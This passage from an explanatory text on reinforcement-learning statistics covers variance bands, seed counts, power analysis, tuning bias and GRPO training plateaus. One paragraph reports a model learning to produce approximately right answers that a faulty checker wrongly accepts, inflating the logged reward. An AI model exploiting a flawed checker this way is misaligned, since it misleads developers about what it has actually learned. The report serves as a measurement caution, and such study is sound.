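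They suggest 5% as a reasonable target, because none of their supervised-learning experiments exceeded it. On 21 control tasks, the spread averaged 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC and 12% for TD-MPC, an algorithm that plans ahead with a learned model. PPO's spread was 33% when they counted only the last 100,000 steps, so differences in when runs start learning don't fully explain it.

Tanaka and Mahmood excluded 27 other tasks from this comparison because, on each, at least one algorithm scored below 200 out of 1,000 even in its 95th-percentile run. When all of an algorithm's runs fail, their scores are close together. A small spread is good only if the scores are high, so Tanaka and Mahmood also report the median.

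Patterson and colleagues prefer tolerance intervals because a percentile estimated from a limited number of runs is uncertain too. An $(\alpha, \beta)$ tolerance interval contains a share $\beta$ of future runs with confidence $1-\alpha$, and their main example uses $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.9$. To compute the interval without assuming how the runs are distributed, they sort the runs and use the binomial distribution to decide how many to drop from each end. With fewer runs, they drop fewer and the interval is wider.

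With few runs this procedure reaches a limit, because it cannot go beyond the worst and best runs in hand. The confidence that the range from worst to best contains at least a share $\beta$ of future runs is

$$1 - n\beta^{\,n-1} + (n-1)\beta^{\,n}.$$

For $\beta = 0.9$, this probability is 8% with five runs, 82% with 30 and just over 95% with 46. A distribution-free interval at the usual settings therefore needs at least 46 runs. Patterson and colleagues used 50. Paul and Nema (2023) plotted the same kind of interval for deep Q-learning in *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step*. They used 30 runs, which is not quite enough for the 95% they state.

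Their experiment still shows why the choice of band matters. The task is to drive an underpowered car up a hill, with a reward of −1 per step. For the setting that reused stored experience most, the average score of individual runs ranged from about −473 to −184. If the scores are close to normal, as Paul and Nema judged by eye, a range of 289 points across 30 runs implies a standard deviation of roughly 70 and a 95% confidence interval for the mean about 50 points wide. A band showing that interval would look narrow even though the worst run scored 289 points below the best.

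Tanaka and Mahmood object that the correction in a tolerance interval makes it harder to interpret than a plain percentile range. Their objection is reasonable for their 100 runs, where the two ranges are fairly close. With five runs, a plain percentile range describes only those five, and in the worked example it still leaves out the failure. They acknowledge that their measure depends on the number of runs and is less suited to expensive training, such as training large language models. For such small samples, plotting every run without a band is probably best.

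Some papers shade the area between the worst and best run. This band includes every failed run, but its width depends on the number of runs. Patterson and colleagues repeated a published SAC experiment that had this shading, using 30 runs instead of five. Their band was noticeably wider, and they suggest the extra runs as a possible reason. A wider worst-to-best band over ten runs therefore doesn't by itself show that an algorithm varies more than one with a narrower band over three.

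### A mean curve that no run follows

On a learning curve, software computes the mean and the band separately at each step, so the mean line can have a shape that no individual run has.

In a hypothetical example, five runs each score 0 until the agent learns to do the task and 1 from then on. The agents learn it at steps 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000.

| Steps | Scores of the five runs | Mean | Mean ± standard deviation |
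|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 199 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.0 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| 200 to 399 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | −0.25 to 0.65 |
| 400 to 599 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | −0.15 to 0.95 |
| 600 to 799 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.05 to 1.15 |
| 800 to 999 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.8 | 0.35 to 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 to 1.00 |

The mean climbs in even steps, and with more runs it would look like a smooth slope. Stopping at step 500 gives either a perfect policy or a useless one, though a reader of the mean curve would naturally expect gradual improvement and a policy of moderate quality by then. Two of the five runs were still at 0 at step 700 and later succeeded, but a developer whose run is at 0 at that step might conclude from the mean curve that something has gone wrong.

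Patterson and colleagues recommend considering a plot of the median run instead. They score each run by its average return over training, find the run in the middle and plot its curve. In their example with 50 runs, this curve was much more jagged than the mean curve, and it gives a better idea of what a single run looks like. A curve of the median at each step differs because it may switch from one run to another as training goes on.

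Tanaka and Mahmood draw every run faintly and highlight the three whose overall scores are at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, a method they call run-wise percentile highlighting. Their plot for PPO, on a task where a simulated walker has to stand up, shows runs with returns from about 200 to 900. The standard-error bands in their plots of the same 100 runs are so narrow that they are hard to see.

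### Interquartile means and performance profiles

Researchers often test an algorithm on many tasks and then have to summarise many runs on each. A few tasks with huge scores can dominate the mean, while the median across tasks would not change even if nearly half of the tasks scored zero. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean. To compute it, researchers convert the scores to a common scale, pool the runs from all tasks, discard the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest.

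A stratified bootstrap gives a confidence interval by resampling runs separately within each task, so every task keeps its weight. Because the interval draws on all the tasks together, it needs fewer runs of each. In tests on 26 Atari games, the intervals were accurate with ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

For a single recipe on a single task, the interquartile mean can leave out the failed runs that a developer needs to know about. Dropping one run from each end of the worked example leaves 0.87, 0.88 and 0.90, which average 0.883, so the failed run has no influence on the result. Patterson and colleagues make the same objection. Some of their deep Q-learning policies for landing a spacecraft flew off into the distance, and a few policies in a task with a cliff learned to jump off it every time. They argue that leaving out those runs ignores a shortcoming of the algorithm. They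 do think the measure makes sense across collections of tasks, where some are trivial and others nearly impossible, which is the use Agarwal and colleagues designed it for.

A performance profile keeps all of the runs. For each possible score $\tau$, it shows the share of runs that did better:

$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{K(\tau)}{MN},$$

where $M$ is the number of tasks, $N$ the number of runs on each, and $K(\tau)$ the number of runs, counted over all the tasks, that scored above $\tau$. In the five-run example the profile is 100% at a score of 0.1, 80% at 0.5, 40% at 0.88 and zero at 0.95. This is convenient for a deployment decision. If the application requires a score above 0.85, the profile gives the share of runs that meet the requirement, which is 80%.

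With so few runs, that share is very uncertain. Four successes in five give a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to 99%. A profile over 26 games with ten runs each is much smoother, because one run moves it by 0.4 percentage points instead of 20. But the pooled profile mixes differences between runs with differences between games, so a low value can mean that training is unreliable or that some games are hard. Tanaka and Mahmood note that separating the two requires a profile for each combination of algorithm and task, which becomes laborious with 59 tasks.

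### Common misreadings

Many plots don't define their shaded band. Seaborn draws a 95% bootstrap interval by default, but one setting changes it to a standard error or a standard deviation. Recent papers vary too. *VI-CuRL* (2026) reports standard deviations across seeds, *RL-IF* (2026) reports standard errors from at least three seeds, and *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 95% confidence intervals from five seeds. *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the stratified bootstrap for its overall results and names the type of interval in each caption.

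A reader can convert one type of band into another if the paper states the type and the number of runs. A standard error of 1 point from three runs corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.7 points and a 95% t-interval of 4.3 points on each side. Without both facts, "± 1" could mean any of these. Under the submission checklist reprinted in *DyJR* (2026), researchers should state whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, and which source of variation it captures. They should also avoid symmetrical bars that extend to impossible values. Two of the bands in the worked example do this, even without counting the tolerance interval.

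The source of variation matters at least as much as the formula. The error bars in *Focal Reward* (2026), which trains language models with reinforcement learning, come from repeated evaluations because repeating the full training with several seeds cost too much. These bars show evaluation noise, so they would be the same width even if the training run had been unusually lucky. The University of Edinburgh course notes *w2d error bars* suggest reporting the standard deviation across retrained models to show how much results would vary if someone trained again.

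Other bands show how much results vary between tasks. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports standard deviations across 20 unseen tasks and states that they do not measure variation between training seeds. A training recipe that produced the same policy every time would still have a wide band of this kind if some tasks were harder than others.

Pooling test episodes across runs makes the band far too narrow. Suppose each of the five scores in the example is a success rate from 100 test episodes. Treating all 500 episodes as independent gives a standard error of 0.019, about a seventh of the correct 0.138. The 95% interval would run from 0.71 to 0.79 and contain none of the five runs' scores. Episodes from one policy all reflect the same random variation in training, so a claim about the recipe still rests on only five independent results.

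Readers also use overlap between bands to judge whether two recipes differ, which is unreliable. Suppose the means are 0.80 and 0.86, each with a standard error of 0.02 from a large number of runs. The 95% intervals, 0.76 to 0.84 and 0.82 to 0.90, overlap. But the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.02^2+0.02^2} = 0.028$, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.005 to 0.115 and excludes zero. Standard-error bands can mislead in the opposite direction. If the means are 0.80 and 0.85, the bands of 0.78 to 0.82 and 0.83 to 0.87 don't overlap, yet the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. Overlap between standard-deviation bands is even less informative, because those bands don't shrink as more runs make the means more precise. Agarwal and colleagues advise computing an interval for the difference whenever the separate intervals overlap.

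Nearly all bands on learning curves are pointwise, so the stated confidence applies to one step at a time. If a curve had 20 independent points, each with a 95% interval, the chance that all 20 intervals contained the true mean would be $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Neighbouring points on a real curve tend to move together, so the actual figure is between 36% and 95%. Someone who searches two curves for a step where the bands separate is making many comparisons and may find a gap by chance.

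The same applies to bands that describe individual runs. Patterson and colleagues compute their tolerance intervals separately at each step, so different runs can fall outside the interval at different steps. Fewer than 90% of runs may therefore stay inside a 90% band throughout training, and a new run that leaves the band for a few steps is not necessarily abnormal.

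## How many runs a conclusion needs

Henderson and colleagues showed that ten runs of the same algorithm with the same settings can look like two different algorithms. They suggested choosing the number of runs by power analysis, a standard way to calculate how much data a study needs to detect an effect of a given size, rather than using a fixed number. The answer depends on how much runs vary and how small a difference matters, and can range from three runs to several hundred.

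### The calculation

Suppose a developer trains an old recipe and a new one $n$ times each and compares the average scores. Let $\delta$ be the true difference between the recipes and $\sigma$ the run-to-run standard deviation, assumed equal for both. The measured difference has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

To keep false alarms to 5%, the developer announces a difference only if the measured gap exceeds $z_\alpha = 1.96$ standard errors in either direction. The measured gap varies around $\delta$, so a real difference will sometimes fall short of this threshold. The power of the test is the chance that it doesn't. For 80% power, $\delta$ has to lie another $z_\beta = 0.84$ standard errors above the threshold, so $\delta = (z_\alpha+z_\beta)\,\mathrm{SE}$. Solving for $n$ gives the number of runs per recipe:

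$$n = \frac{2(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

| Run-to-run standard deviation | 5-point gain | 3-point gain | 2-point gain | 1-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 44 | 98 | 392 |
| 2 points | 3 | 7 | 16 | 63 |
| 1 point | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 points | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. The smallest entries are too low because the formula treats $\sigma$ as known, while a real test has to estimate it from the same runs. One run per recipe gives no estimate of $\sigma$. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, three runs of each recipe would detect a 2-point gain about 95% of the time.

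Verma applies this formula with a standard deviation of 5 points, measured in small-budget projects, and concludes that most published 2-point gains would not hold up. That conclusion is probably too harsh for the 2026 language-model papers that measured spreads of about a point, where four or five runs might be enough. Verma also grades gains by the number of seeds behind them, but not consistently. A caption calls a 5-point gain "already defensible at three" seeds, while the table rates it only "suggestive" and the formula requires 16.

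### The spread is also an estimate

The formula needs a value for $\sigma$, which usually comes from a few pilot runs. If scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation $s$ estimated from $m$ runs has a 95% confidence interval of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{m-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \quad\text{to}\quad s\sqrt{\frac{m-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}},$$

where the two $\chi^2$ values are percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. Because $n$ depends on the square of $\sigma$, the uncertainty in the number of runs is much larger. The last column below applies to a gain as large as the measured standard deviation, for which the formula gives 16 runs.

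| Pilot runs | True spread as a multiple of the estimate | Runs per recipe that may be needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 5 to 620 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 6 to 130 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 8 to 53 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 10 to 34 |

A pilot of three runs gives very little information about how many runs the full comparison needs. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) describe a case in which five pilot runs underestimate both recipes' spreads by 40%, so the sample-size formula calls for 7 runs when the comparison needs 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main experiment than the formula calls for.

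Twenty pilot runs will often take more compute than the experiment itself. Pooling the spreads of several similar recipes takes less. Five recipes with three runs each give ten degrees of freedom, which narrows the interval to between 0.70 and 1.8 times the estimate. Pooling only works if the spread between runs is similar for each recipe.

### Tests and their error rates

Colas and colleagues also give an example of a false positive. They compared two sets of five HalfCheetah runs as if they came from different algorithms, though the same program produced both. The difference was significant by two methods. Welch's t-test, the usual test for a difference in means when spreads may differ, gave p = 0.031, and a bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564 points.

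Another comparison tested two variants of one algorithm with five runs each. They averaged 3,523 and 4,905, with p = 0.1. By the power calculation, five runs each had a 51% chance of missing a true difference of that size, and ten were recommended. With ten runs each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323 and p was 0.0037, so stopping at five would have missed the difference. Basing the calculation on the observed gap, as was done here, is risky because a gap that is large by chance makes the required number of runs look too small. It's safer to use the smallest gain that would change the decision.

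*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) used simulations to measure the error rates of six tests. The table shows how often Welch's test detected a real gain when scores were normally distributed.

| Runs per recipe | Gain of half a standard deviation | Gain of one standard deviation | Gain of two standard deviations |
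|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 86% | over 99% |
| 100 | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

With three runs per recipe, an ordinary t-test usually misses a true gain of one standard deviation. To pass the test, the measured gap must be at least 2.3 times the measured standard deviation, so such a gain is detected only when the measured gap is too large or the measured standard deviation too small. The few experiments that do detect the gain therefore tend to exaggerate it.

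Some tests appear more powerful with few runs because they raise more false alarms. With three runs, the bootstrap detected the one-standard-deviation gain 41% of the time, but it also reported differences between identical distributions far more than 5% of the time. Colas and colleagues advise against using it with fewer than 50 runs per recipe, up from 20 in their earlier paper. Rank-based tests also raised too many false alarms when one recipe's scores were skewed and the other's were symmetrical, and more runs made this worse.

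One recommendation is to use Welch's test, with a stricter threshold such as 1% when scores may not be normal. At 1%, detecting a gain of one standard deviation takes 24 runs instead of 16. A developer who compares a new recipe with five others and wants a 5% chance of any false alarm needs the same 24 runs, because the usual correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 1%.

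They also trained two real algorithms, SAC and TD3, 192 times each on HalfCheetah. SAC was better by 0.93 standard deviations. They estimated that detecting this difference takes 10 to 15 runs, somewhat fewer than the 18 or 19 that the formula gives. Both estimates are well above the usual three to five.

### Failures need their own count

Averages can hide occasional failures, so a developer concerned about them needs to calculate separately how likely a set of runs is to miss them. A recipe that fails in 30% of runs still has a 34% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

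To find out how high the rate could be, look for the failure rate $p$ at which $n$ successes in a row would happen only 5% of the time. This gives a 95% upper bound of

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

which is roughly $3/n$ once $n$ is large.

| Successful runs, no failures | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

This bound requires only independent runs and a definition of failure chosen in advance. Unlike the power calculation, it doesn't require an estimate of the spread or an assumption that scores are normal. Comparing two failure rates also takes many runs. Showing that a new recipe cuts failures from 30% to 10%, with the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% power, takes about 60 runs of each recipe.

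A 30% failure rate matters less if someone tests each policy before using it. If the test reliably catches failures, a usable policy takes 1.4 training runs on average, which may be acceptable. A system that retrains every night and deploys the result without a test would put a failed policy into use about three nights in ten.

### What happened when researchers added runs

Agarwal and colleagues tested how reliable published comparisons are on the Atari 100k benchmark, which gives an algorithm 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, on each of 26 games. Most published results used three or five runs per game. Agarwal's team trained five published algorithms 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew small subsets of the runs to see what a laboratory with fewer runs might have reported.

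The median across games, the usual summary on this benchmark, varied so much that it needs an estimated 50 to 100 runs. One published ranking may have been in the wrong order. The expected median also changed systematically with the number of runs. For an algorithm called SPR, it differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100 runs, more than a third of SPR's 0.08 lead over a competitor.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had artificially raised. Detecting a 25% improvement in the median took about 25 runs, and a 10% improvement took about 100. Using the interquartile mean took fewer runs, so a better summary statistic can partly replace extra runs. More runs would not have fixed the comparison between two other algorithms, CURL and DER. CURL had beaten DER partly because its published score came from a more generous scoring method. When they scored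 DER the same way, it came out far ahead of CURL's published result.

For language models, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that many reported gains disappeared even without retraining. They tested released checkpoints ten times each on AIME'24, a 30-problem mathematics competition, changing only the random choices in how the model generated its answers. One more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that several of the projects started from averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between tests.

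Other researchers had used reinforcement learning to train three Open-RS models from the same starting model, and had reported gains of 10 to 15%. In the repeated tests, the three scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, none significantly better than the starting model. DeepScaleR, also trained from that model, improved to 37.0%. It also improved from 22.3% to 30.3% on the following year's competition, where several other models' gains shrank. Reinforcement learning also produced clear gains in models without earlier reasoning training. One with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 51.7% to 73.5% on a 500-problem test.

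Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluation seeds on small tests. They tested only released checkpoints, so their results don't show how often the same training would produce an equally good checkpoint. Changing the hardware also moved one model's AIME'24 score by up to 8 points, an effect that repeated tests on a single machine would not reveal.

### Adding runs until the answer is clear

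Fixing the number of runs in advance wastes computing time if the difference turns out to be large. Starting with a few seeds and adding more only if a test finds no significant difference can save time, but each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. When there is no real difference, testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of seeds, and stopping at the first significant result, gives a false positive about 14% of the time.

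Sequential tests allow for repeated testing by making each individual test stricter. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) describes one for reinforcement learning. In the paper's example, researchers train each algorithm five times and compare the averages. The program then shuffles the algorithm labels among the runs many times to estimate how large a gap could arise by chance. If the real gap is large enough by comparison, the experiment ends. Otherwise, each algorithm gets five more runs, up to a limit set in advance.

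Mathieu and colleagues compared algorithms with a limit of 30 runs. Five runs each were enough to show that SAC beat PPO on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, it took ten runs to show that SAC beat two other algorithms, and the comparison with PPO was still undecided after all 30. They report that result as equal performance, but it's safer to say that 30 runs did not reveal a difference, since a small one could still exist.

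With few runs, AdaStop's guarantee applies to testing whether two sets of scores come from the same distribution, not whether their averages are equal. Two recipes with equal averages but very different spreads could therefore produce a positive result. This makes a positive result after five runs weaker evidence than it appears to be that the averages differ.

### Gains that come from tuning

These calculations assume that nobody used the runs to choose the recipe. In practice, developers try many settings, such as learning rates, and keep the one with the best score. Suppose 20 settings are equally good and runs have a standard deviation of 5 points. With one run per setting, the best of the 20 will score about 9 points above the true average, but its expected gain on new seeds is zero. The excess falls to about 5 points with three runs per setting and about 3 with ten.

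*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) measured this effect with automatic tuning tools. One task was Acrobot, in which the policy swings up a two-link arm and a lower score is better. The table shows PPO's average score on the seeds used for tuning and on new ones. DEHB tries many settings in shortened runs and continues with the promising ones, while random search tries settings at random.

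| Tuning seeds | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

DEHB's settings looked better on the tuning seeds but did much worse on new ones. One possible reason is that DEHB tries more settings, so it has more chances to find one with a lucky score. The settings it chose were also bad in their own right. Eimer and colleagues found that the best single runs sometimes came from unstable settings with a poor median, and a search that selects for the best score will favour such settings.

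Tuning on more seeds did not reliably help. Random search did best on new seeds after tuning on three or ten, while DEHB got worse with more than one. The total budget was only ten full runs, and Eimer and colleagues suggest that using several seeds makes the search harder. They recommend keeping separate seeds for the final test and giving the old method the same tuning budget as the new one. Comparing the new method's score on its tuning seeds with the old method's score on test seeds would favour the new method even if the two were identical.

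Tuning also affects rankings. Patterson and colleagues trained four algorithms 250 times at every setting on six small tasks, then used the results to simulate 10,000 papers that tuned and compared the algorithms with fewer runs. With three runs, the simulated papers ranked the algorithms wrongly 7% to 54% of the time, depending on the task. With 30 runs, the error rate was 22% on Acrobot, and with 100 runs it was at most 1% on every task.

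Researchers can reduce the number of runs by trying every setting a few times, choosing one setting for all tasks, and then training that setting many more times. For 50 settings on one task, three tuning runs per setting and 100 final runs add up to 250, compared with 5,000 for running every setting 100 times. The final average is free of selection bias as long as it excludes the tuning runs.

### When a run is too expensive to repeat

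Few projects do this many runs. Mathieu and colleagues counted runs in papers from a leading machine-learning conference in 2022. Of 18 papers that used a popular set of simulated robots, 11 had three to five runs and only three had more than ten. Verma (2026) describes one or three seeds as usual for reinforcement learning on language models. The 2026 papers that measured the spread between runs mostly used three runs for their main recipe, sometimes with a single run for a comparison. With three runs per recipe, a team can reliably detect only gains of about three standard deviations or more. That may be enough for a 3-point gain when runs differ by less than a point, but not for the 1-point differences that many papers also discuss.

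The usual defence of relying on a single run is that repeats take too much compute. Five runs on each of the 50 or more games in the full Atari benchmark take over 1,000 GPU-days, according to Agarwal and colleagues. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues took 100,000 GPU-hours, so comparing two recipes at that scale with 16 runs each would take 3.2 million GPU-hours. Mathieu and colleagues accept that enough repeats are impossible when a run lasts weeks or months. These compute demands are a good reason not to require repeats, but they don't make a single run more informative about the recipe. Developers can instead use several kinds of evidence that take less compute.

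**Repeats at small scale.** A developer can train a smaller model several times and use the spread in its results to judge a difference at full size. This is unreliable if the spread changes with model size. In competition-programming experiments by Zheng and colleagues, the larger model varied less, but they tested only two sizes, with three runs each. Small runs also can't reveal a failure that only happens in large or long ones. Comparing the old and new recipes at several sizes helps. If the recipes were equally good, the new one would win at all five of five sizes only about 3% of the time. Consistent wins are therefore good evidence even with one run per size, provided the developer reports every size tried.

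**Paired seeds.** Here the developer gives both recipes the same seed, data order and test questions, and analyses the difference within each pair. If the paired scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number of pairs is

$$n = \frac{2(1-\rho)(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs. In reinforcement learning the correlation may be close to zero, because two runs soon generate different experience even when they start identically. Colas and colleagues treat runs as unpaired. Sharing test questions is more dependable, since a hard question lowers both scores. Running both recipes once on the same seed still gives only one pair.

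**Less noisy evaluation.** The spread between measured scores includes evaluation noise as well as real differences between policies:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{measured}} = \sigma^2_{\text{runs}} + \sigma^2_{\text{evaluation}}.$$

Suppose the real spread is 1 point, each run answers 200 randomly drawn questions, and the model gets about half of them right. The evaluation noise is then 3.5 points, and detecting a 3-point gain takes 24 runs per recipe. With 2,000 questions, the noise falls to 1.1 points and only 4 runs per recipe are needed. Adding questions is often the improvement that takes the least compute, because testing usually takes much less than training. Once evaluation noise is well below the real spread, more questions hardly help.

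Changing the training can also reduce the spread. Verma reports that storing weights in a 4-bit format instead of a 16-bit one cut the standard deviation to about a third, and the required runs from 56 to about 7. The reduction in runs follows from the formula, but the measured ratio of standard deviations may be unreliable, because with five runs of each version, even a threefold difference would just miss significance at the 5% level. Changing the recipe to reduce variance may also lower the average.

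**Claims that one run can support.** Verma defends a single-seed result for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one checks it. The share of the draft that the larger model accepted varied little between prompts and changed by only 1.6 points across sampling settings, so Verma put the uncertainty at about 2 points either way. This is reasonable for a measurement of one finished system, where each prompt serves as a repeat. Verma also argues more broadly that steady results within a trial show that seeds matter little, but this doesn't extend to training, where a lucky run can give steady results too.

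According to Verma, one seed cannot support claims of small training gains or stability. The book gives an example of this mistake, in which Verma claimed from a single seed that the 4-bit format did not reduce quality, then withdrew the claim after checking it against the required number of runs. When a single result fails to repeat, Verma advises checking for software changes before blaming the seed, because a library update once caused such a failure.

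One run is enough to show that a result is possible. It can also support a comparison if the old recipe already has many runs. Suppose ten runs of the old recipe average 60%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If scores are normal, a further run of the same recipe should land within

$$60 \pm 2.26 \times 1 \times \sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{10}},$$

or between 57.6% and 62.4%, 95% of the time. A single run of the new recipe at 66% would be strong evidence of a real change, as long as it was the only attempt and the developer tested it in the same way. It would not show whether the new recipe usually reaches 66%, or how often it fails.

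## Whether a flat curve means that training is finished

A plateau can be the end of learning or the stretch before a sudden jump, and the score alone often can't tell them apart. Curves usually go flat for one of four reasons:

- The policy has learned all it can from this recipe.
- The reward no longer separates better answers from worse ones, so the policy has nothing to learn from.
- The policy succeeds too rarely to learn quickly, but successes are slowly becoming more common.
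- The policy is improving, but the plotted measure doesn't register it.

Continuing the same training wastes compute if the curve is flat because the policy has learned all it can or because the reward no longer distinguishes better answers from worse ones. In the second case, new data or a different reward may restart progress. Stopping is a mistake if successes are becoming more common despite the flat curve, or if the measure lags behind the policy's improvement.

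### Groups of answers with identical rewards

Many language-model projects train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant, which compares each answer with the average for the same prompt, as in the mathematics runs of Khatri and colleagues. For a group of $G$ answers with mean reward $\bar r$, the algorithm converts each reward $r_i$ as follows:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s+\epsilon}$$

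Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The advantage $A_i$ sets how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that answer. If one answer in a group of four is right, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero.

Suppose each answer is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers, and so is informative, is

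$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate on the prompt | Informative groups, G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |

A batch of 48 prompts with 16 answers each contains 768 answers. If the success rate is 0.1% on every prompt, an update contains less than one right answer on average, and 46% of updates contain none. At 0.001%, a right answer turns up about once in 130 updates, so a few hundred flat updates are unsurprising.

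Two models with the same average success rate can have very different shares of informative groups. If a model solves every problem half the time, its pass rate is 50% and nearly all of its groups are informative, but a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has the same pass rate and no informative groups. The share of uninformative groups is therefore worth plotting next to the reward.

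Larger groups help only modestly. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) describes a coding model with 3 billion parameters whose success rate had fallen to 2% by step 200. About 85% of its groups of eight gave no gradient, which matches the formula. For groups of 16, the formula gives 72%.

A faulty checker can also make a group's rewards identical. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), one checker accepted answers that were only approximately right. As the model learned to produce such answers, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned a reward, and training stalled below the level that a correct checker would have allowed. The logged reward in such a run is close to its maximum, so the developer could easily conclude that the model has mastered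 the task.

Random checker errors did much less harm in the same experiments. Moderate random noise delayed training but hardly changed the final performance. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason, based on the quantity

$$J = \text{TPR}-\text{FPR},$$

where TPR is the share of right answers that the checker accepts and FPR is the share of wrong ones. While $J$ is above zero, errors mainly slow learning down. At zero the model stands still, and below zero it gets worse. The approximate checker probably fits this account too. If it accepted nearly all right answers and came to accept nearly all wrong ones, its $J$ would have drifted towards zero during the run, although it may have started well above.

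### Plateaus that end in a jump

A simple model shows why a long plateau can come before a fast rise. Suppose training changes only the log-odds of solving a single problem, $\theta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the algorithm subtracts the group mean without dividing by $s$. The average push on $\theta$ then equals the average variance of the rewards within a group:

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{G-1}{G}.$$

A small change in $\theta$ moves $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so for large groups $p$ grows at a rate proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$. In arbitrary units of time, $p$ takes about 905 to rise from 0.1% to 1%, 95 to rise from 1% to 10%, and 27 to rise from 10% to 90%. It is below 1% for 88% of that time, and an ordinary plot looks flat there. The same rule applies throughout, so the steep rise at the end does not reflect a sudden discovery. Dividing by $s$ gives rare successes more weight and shortens the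 plateau.

Real runs can look much like this. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a small programming language based on a puzzle game in which factories sort robots by their coloured tape. In one family of 742 training problems, the model must program a factory that accepts only tapes containing a given colour sequence. The starting model, with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO made no progress, because a program earned a reward only if it passed every test case, and none did.

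Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. That reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than 1% of programs fully correct. From that checkpoint they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, and the share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps. It then rose sharply and ended close to 100%, so a developer who stopped after 300 flat steps would have missed the improvement.

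In a second experiment, the model wrote programs to simulate bouncing balls. The share of fully correct programs jumped from near zero to about 70% around step 200. Sun and colleagues call such jumps grokking, a term for sudden success long after training seems to have stalled.

The same preparation failed on a harder family of factory puzzles. The share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. Another comparison used two sets of practice problems of similar difficulty. The model learned to solve the target puzzles almost perfectly after practising on pattern matching, but its pass rate stayed low after it practised on numerical comparisons. The outcome depended on how closely the practice problems resembled the target, which the target's flat curve could not show.

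A run can also end too early to show a late rise. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares reward designs with three seeds, but the runs end at steps 180, 230 and 310. With a reward only for exactly right answers, the late rise appears in the 310-step run. The seed may explain this, or the other two runs may have stopped too soon.

### A theory of when progress stalls

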